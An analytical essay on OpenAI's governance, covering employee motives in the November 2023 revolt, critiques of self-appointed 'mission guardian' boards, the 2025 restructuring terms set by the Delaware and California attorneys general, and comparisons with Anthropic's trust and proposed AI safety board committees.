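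The comparison with Amazon is weaker than it looks, because the signatories there were a tiny part of a huge workforce and no rival had promised to hire them all. More importantly, they were asking their employer to give up revenue, while OpenAI's employees were asking for the return of a chief executive under whom their shares had nearly tripled in value. A better test would be a nonprofit whose staff made some sacrifice to prevail over its leaders. Hwang and Lund's footnote on Kiva, a nonprofit that channels small loans to entrepreneurs, comes closer. In 2021 some of Kiva's lenders went on strike over opaque interest rates, executive pay and a growing focus on returns, and Kiva responded with fuller reporting.

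OpenAI is also an awkward case for their theory. Hwang and Lund argue that paying people in stock can crowd out their commitment to a purpose, and OpenAI paid its people in stock. They note that the profit caps limited how much employees could gain, but the caps were generous. By the figures they cite, Microsoft could collect about $92 billion in profit on its $13 billion before reaching its limit. (The Harvard students' figure is $1.3 trillion because they apply the first investors' hundredfold cap to Microsoft's money.) Their evidence that recruits gave up higher pay elsewhere comes from an article of April 2016, when OpenAI was a few months old, so we can learn little from it about the hundreds who joined later. Stakeholders can hold a nonprofit to its purpose only if that purpose is clear and specific, they add in *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise*, their summary for the CLS Blue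 Sky Blog, but OpenAI's "benefits all of humanity" is neither.

Hwang and Lund concede that employee enforcement can also be a "principal cost", the harm done when people with power over an organisation's managers use it badly. Whether the employees' actions in November 2023 were such a cost depends partly on why they signed the open letter.

### Money or mission

The share sale is the best evidence that money motivated employees. They had had few chances to sell their equity, and the firing threatened the next one. Time also mentions that the staff "held valuable equity" in its account of the campaign to reinstate Altman. This evidence shows that employees had a financial motive, but not that they acted on it. Someone who cared only about the mission would also have signed the letter if they thought the company's collapse would end that mission.

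The letter's appeals to the mission are also weak evidence of employees' motives, because those worried about their shares had every reason to make the same appeals. The threat to join Microsoft is more revealing, though neither concern for the mission nor concern for their shares easily explains it. Microsoft had no nonprofit board to protect the mission, and a mass departure would have wrecked the value of the employees' OpenAI shares unless Microsoft made up the loss. The threat makes most sense if few of them expected to carry it out.

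Peer pressure may have increased the number of signatures. In their article for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Peregrine, Louthian and Elson compared the revolt to "informal unionization without the actual union". Unions usually hold strike votes in secret, but an open letter can reveal who didn't sign. With senior executives already behind Altman and his return looking likely, refusing to sign took some courage. That more than nine in ten employees signed is therefore weaker evidence of either kind of conviction than it seems.

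Employees' later behaviour is a little more informative. Fried and Reiter note that the researchers reported to care most about safety left. Fan and Nguyen write of a "superalignment defection", referring to OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Anyone who signed in 2023 and later left over safety may well have signed because they cared about the mission, then changed their mind about Altman.

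OpenAI's 2025 proposal to remove the profit caps set money against mission more clearly. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* reports that Altman told employees in May that they were moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) recounts that twelve former employees filed a court brief against the loss of nonprofit control. They thought it would betray OpenAI's mission and tempt the company to skimp on safety. Former employees also signed the open letter *Not for Private Gain*. The staff who had threatened to resign over Altman made no comparable stand for the nonprofit's control. This is some evidence that money, or at least loyalty to Altman, mattered more to them than the mission, but current employees also had jobs to lose.

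The order in which employees signed the letter would be better evidence of their motives than the final list, since almost everyone ended up on it. If they signed for money, people with large unsold stakes should have signed sooner than recent hires with little equity, and support should have jumped once Microsoft offered everyone a job. If they signed for the mission, the size of a stake should have made little difference, and signatories should have been prominent among the critics of 2025. Private messages from that weekend would also help.

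The employees' motives matter more for judging the outcome than for explaining it. Because they could all leave for Microsoft, they were able to defeat the board whatever their motives. If most of them wanted to protect the mission, their power is a safeguard that boards should learn to use. But it is the main pressure a mission-driven board has to withstand if most wanted to protect their shares.

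### What the directors themselves concluded

Two of the ousted directors, Toner and McCauley (2024), stood by Altman's dismissal in a May 2024 article in The Economist, *AI Firms Mustn't Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI's Board*. According to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), they thought later developments, including Altman's return to the board and the loss of senior safety staff, boded ill for OpenAI's experiment in self-governance.

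Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied on behalf of the new board in the same magazine. They rejected the account of events, relied on WilmerHale's review, and wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". They also pointed to a new safety committee and to voluntary commitments OpenAI had made to the White House, Business Insider reported. But they agreed that AI needs effective regulation.

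Their reply mostly addresses whether Altman deserved to be fired, not whether a board can uphold such a decision against investors and employees. Even on the first question, it offers little evidence. A commenter on *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, pointed out that Altman's openness with directors who had taken him back is weak evidence of how he treated the ones who fired him.

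*OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* also relays the opinion of Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, who thought the directors meant well but made the wrong choice. He argued that even if they had been right, they owed everyone affected a clear and convincing explanation. Mowshowitz thinks the attempt failed because they never gave one. His explanation is a serious alternative to the view that the board was bound to lose, because the directors could have divided their opponents by laying out their evidence on the first day. The employees who cared most about the mission would then have had a reason not to sign.

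## Whether self-appointed directors answer to too few people, and how their powers were redrawn

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, use the term "mission guardians" for directors who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Most scholars of the OpenAI crisis worry that such directors will give way to investors, employees and founders. Fried and Reiter are just as worried about the damage these directors can do before they give way.

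Unlike ordinary directors, who act for shareholders, mission guardians are "agents without principals". A company also can't easily reward them for good work, because nobody can measure benefit to humanity the way they measure profit. Fried and Reiter accept the usual fear that guardians will do too little, but add that guardians may also do too much, harming investors and bringing about the opposite of what the guardians wanted. They think this "double trouble" has happened at two of the three companies that have ever combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors.

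### The ice cream precedent

The first was Ben & Jerry's, which the consumer goods group Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever took charge of finance and operations but left the social mission and the integrity of the brand to a separate board, where nine of the eleven seats went to directors who chose one another. Any disputes stayed private for two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they opposed sales in occupied Palestinian territory. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee sued. Unilever settled in 2022 by giving him permanent ownership of the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories.

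The harm to investors is less certain than Fried and Reiter suggest. They report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value, but the company published disappointing results at about the same time, and the headline of the news report they cite attributes the loss to rising commodity prices. In a later settlement with the directors, Unilever promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups, and then $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers, though the directors sued again over whether it had kept its word. Fried and Reiter see these payments as a further cost to investors, but the directors could reasonably have seen them as a partial success.

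Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025. The new owner imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the board's chair and two colleagues, and the remaining self-appointed directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. They are challenging the changes in court. If they lose, they were less secure than the paper's label for them, "fully insulated", implies.

### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are no comfort

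Investors in OpenAI might look instead to Hershey, the American chocolate maker, and Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. Self-appointed people control both, Hershey through a charitable trust and Novo Nordisk through a foundation, and both have public shareholders. Fried and Reiter answer with a distinction that Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg draw in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026), between nonprofits that control a company for the income and those that control one to make sure it follows a mission.

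Hershey's trust supports a school, so its trustees would breach their duty if they appointed directors who sacrificed profit for other goals. Novo Nordisk's foundation needs dividends to pay for medical research and other good works. In both cases, the controlling body shares most of its interests with the other shareholders. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, may have to give up profit to carry out its mission.

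This distinction also weakens Hwang and Lund's example of Carlsberg, which, like Novo Nordisk, is a Danish foundation-owned company. We can learn little about OpenAI from a brewery whose profits support its foundation.

However, OpenAI no longer falls clearly on one side. In October 2025 the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that this could bias the Foundation towards speed when the public needs caution. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the money may make directors less willing to sacrifice profit, but only "on the margin", which seems to understate the influence of a $130 billion stake.

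### How much two cases can prove

Fried and Reiter count only three companies because they leave out those whose missions suit investors, such as Hershey, and those without investors, such as Patagonia and Bosch. Of the three, only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI gave investors no way to remove the guardians. Both arrangements failed, though the one at Ben & Jerry's lasted 20 years first. Fried and Reiter do not claim that every such arrangement will fail.

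OpenAI's directors certainly put investors' money at risk when they fired Altman, but lasting harm is harder to find. A 26% stake in the company was worth $130 billion in October 2025, which implies a total value of $500 billion. That is nearly six times the $86 billion valuation under discussion at the time of the firing, though new investment accounts for some of the rise.

The directors failed in their immediate aim, because Altman came back. It is unproven that they also made OpenAI less safe, and Fried and Reiter say only that they "may well" have. Fried and Reiter's evidence is that safety-minded people later left, including Sutskever and Murati, but both had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. People had also been leaving over safety for years. According to Fan and Nguyen, Anthropic's founders left over such concerns in 2020. Blaming the firing for the later departures would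 require knowing who would have stayed without it.

The directors' motives are uncertain too. Fried and Reiter concede that the board may just have disliked Altman, but reply that double trouble followed whatever the reason. That is a fair answer for investors but a weaker one for the mission, since WilmerHale found that the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because they were worried about OpenAI's products. Fried and Reiter also doubt that directors answerable to investors would have caused either crisis. They are probably right, because OpenAI's investors wanted to keep Altman, but the investors' preference doesn't show whether he deserved to stay.

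Fried discloses that he has acted as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers, but he doesn't say which dispute. He and Reiter also thank Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board when Altman returned, for comments, along with scholars who disagree with them. These facts don't refute the argument, but they matter more in a paper that rests on two cases than they would in a large study.

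Their near-term forecast is close to the conventional one. They expect OpenAI's current directors to be tempted to put profit or growth first. Now that rivals have caught up, restraint at OpenAI would achieve less, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy". He worries about their successors in 10 or 20 years.

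### What the attorneys general changed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. The nonprofit would have held a large stake but lost control. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The final terms appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025).

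The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the PBC board's meetings but cannot be a member of that board.

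This is less than the nonprofit had before. The mission took priority in everything under the 2019 structure, but now does so only in safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for leaving out lobbying, for example. It also notes that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer end at artificial general intelligence, so the board can no longer keep such a system off the market by declaring that it has arrived.

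A repeat of the 2023 firing would probably fall outside the rule as well. Directors who dismissed a chief executive for lack of candour, with no safety issue involved, would have to weigh shareholders' interests against the mission. Delaware law sets a low standard for that decision, as Fried and Reiter explain. It protects directors who are informed and have no personal interest in the decision, unless no sensible person would approve of it. While the company is unlisted, only holders of at least 2% of its shares can sue. The old directors would have been most vulnerable to a claim that they were not informed, because they fired Altman without a full inquiry.

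The memorandum also requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent. It uses the ordinary definition and leaves the question of compromising ties to "the determination of the PBC Board", so the board judges its own members' independence. This is common at American companies, but Not For Private Gain already questions some of OpenAI's choices because of the directors' ties to the company through other organisations. The definition doesn't expressly bar independent directors from holding shares, whereas in 2023 OpenAI stressed that its independent directors held none.

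The attorneys general did give the directors someone to answer to. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the PBC's mission. Its board members must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and the PBC's senior staff every quarter. The state can also hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to review the transactions it is notified about. This partly addresses Tallarita's complaint that such officials are overstretched. Fried and Reiter still doubt that the attorneys general will have the resolve, means or political clout to act.

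### Two boards with mostly the same members

At first, all eight of the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, including Altman. Fried and Reiter take this to mean that the guardians run the company directly, which they think should worry investors. Not For Private Gain instead argues that the Foundation's power to dismiss the shared directors is close to meaningless if they are loyal mainly to the company. That concern looks better founded for now, since even Fried and Reiter expect growth to tempt these directors. California requires yearly training to help shared directors keep their two sets of duties apart, and the PBC's own chief compliance officer helps provide it.

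Both states also required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's controlling trust. He joined the safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. His appointment fits Delaware's wording but may not fit California's, which specifies a "current" director. That could mean someone who was already serving in October 2025, before Christiano joined the board.

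Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026, according to *OpenAI appoints fintech chiefs to governance boards* (Tarre, 2026). If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now serve on both. Inside Philanthropy (2026) also reported in mid-2026 that most of the Foundation's directors served on both.

It is unclear whether the Foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", because there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the company. He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit tried to do so and lost. But neither Fried and Reiter nor the OpenAI Foundation's announcement of Christiano's appointment mentions any release that the safety committee has stopped. Managers may still hold a model back because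 they expect the committee to object, and outsiders would not see this.

### The shareholders' power to remove directors

The 2025 structure gives investors one formal power they lacked in 2023. Holders of two-thirds of the shares not held by the Foundation can remove PBC directors, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12-month period.

In October 2025 Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and employees and other investors held 47%. Together that makes 74%, and a removal needs two-thirds of it:

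74% × 2/3 ≈ 49.3%

Assuming one vote per share, the employees and other investors could not reach that figure without Microsoft, so Microsoft could block any removal. To pass one, it would need the support of slightly under half of the remaining shares. Issuing new shares would change these numbers.

On a board of nine, shareholders could remove three directors in a year, and the Foundation would then choose their replacements. Removing all nine would take just over two years, and the Foundation would have picked every new director. A director whom shareholders removed could also stay on the Foundation's board and on its safety committee.

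Fried and Reiter conclude that the power has "little bite", while Not For Private Gain argues that any such power weakens the nonprofit's control. The power is nearly useless for taking over the company, but it could still deter individual directors, because a third of the board is enough to include its two or three most outspoken members.

### Anthropic's kill switch

Anthropic is also a PBC, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of its seven directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. According to Fried and Reiter, certain board decisions may need the support of either 61% of the directors or one particular director elected by investors. Four out of seven is 57%, so the trust's appointees could not make those decisions alone. Anthropic has not published the agreement that lists them.

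Anthropic's most distinctive feature is its kill switch. A large enough majority of stockholders can rewrite the trust without the trustees' consent, and so presumably dismiss the trustees and the directors they appointed. When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, Anthropic had not disclosed the majority required, though its advisers had said that it rises over time.

Fried and Reiter expect the threat alone to keep guardians within bounds, but admit that it also makes guardians more likely to do too little. They think investors would be unlikely to use the switch when humanity was really at risk. This is the weakest part of their case for the switch, because people seldom agree in advance on whether a danger is real, and investors with money at stake have a reason to decide that it isn't. Gioino reported that Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June 2026 for a stock market listing. A listing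 could make the problem worse by spreading the shares among many small holders, none of whom need to feel responsible for the result. It could also make the required majority harder to assemble.

A kill switch might not have saved the opponents of Toner and her colleagues much time in 2023. OpenAI's investors and employees forced out most of the directors in five days without one, which is hard to reconcile with calling those directors "fully insulated". But they did it by threatening to leave the company without staff, and a formal vote would have been a less dangerous way to settle the dispute.

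OpenAI is expected to list its shares too. Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement should its structure make listing difficult.

### Proposals for reform

In *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), slides for a July conference in Hamburg, Stavros Gadinis argues that a company's legal form gives directors discretion over safety, but that no form settles how they should use it. He wants courts to examine how AI companies reach their safety decisions.

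He sees more promise in Delaware directors' existing duty to monitor the risks most critical to their business. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenager. He argues that verdicts like this make users' safety a risk that boards must monitor. This could matter at OpenAI because the PBC, unlike the nonprofit, has shareholders who might sue over a failure of oversight. But the duty only requires directors to pay attention to such risks, and companies still decide most of what to do about them in their own internal rules.

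His example of such rules failing comes from OpenAI. In June 2025, its systems flagged a user for planning gun violence, and safety staff urged the company to tell the authorities. Its leaders closed the user's account instead, because the case did not meet their internal threshold for reporting. The user later carried out the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada. A board committee that reviews model releases might never hear of such a decision.

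Fan and Nguyen propose changing state corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety, made up of three independent directors with expertise in the subject. They model it on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. Its members would consult inside and outside experts, recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require regular audits. The trade association for venture capital firms might keep a list of willing candidates.

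OpenAI's committee is stronger in one respect, because it can stop a release while the proposed committee would mainly advise. The proposal's advantage is that it would cover the whole industry. Fried and Reiter point out that guardians at one or two companies do society little good if rivals without them rush to take up whatever those companies abandon. But Fan and Nguyen do not explain how committee members would keep their seats if investors who control the board wanted to remove them. One state also could not close the gap alone, because a company can choose where to incorporate.
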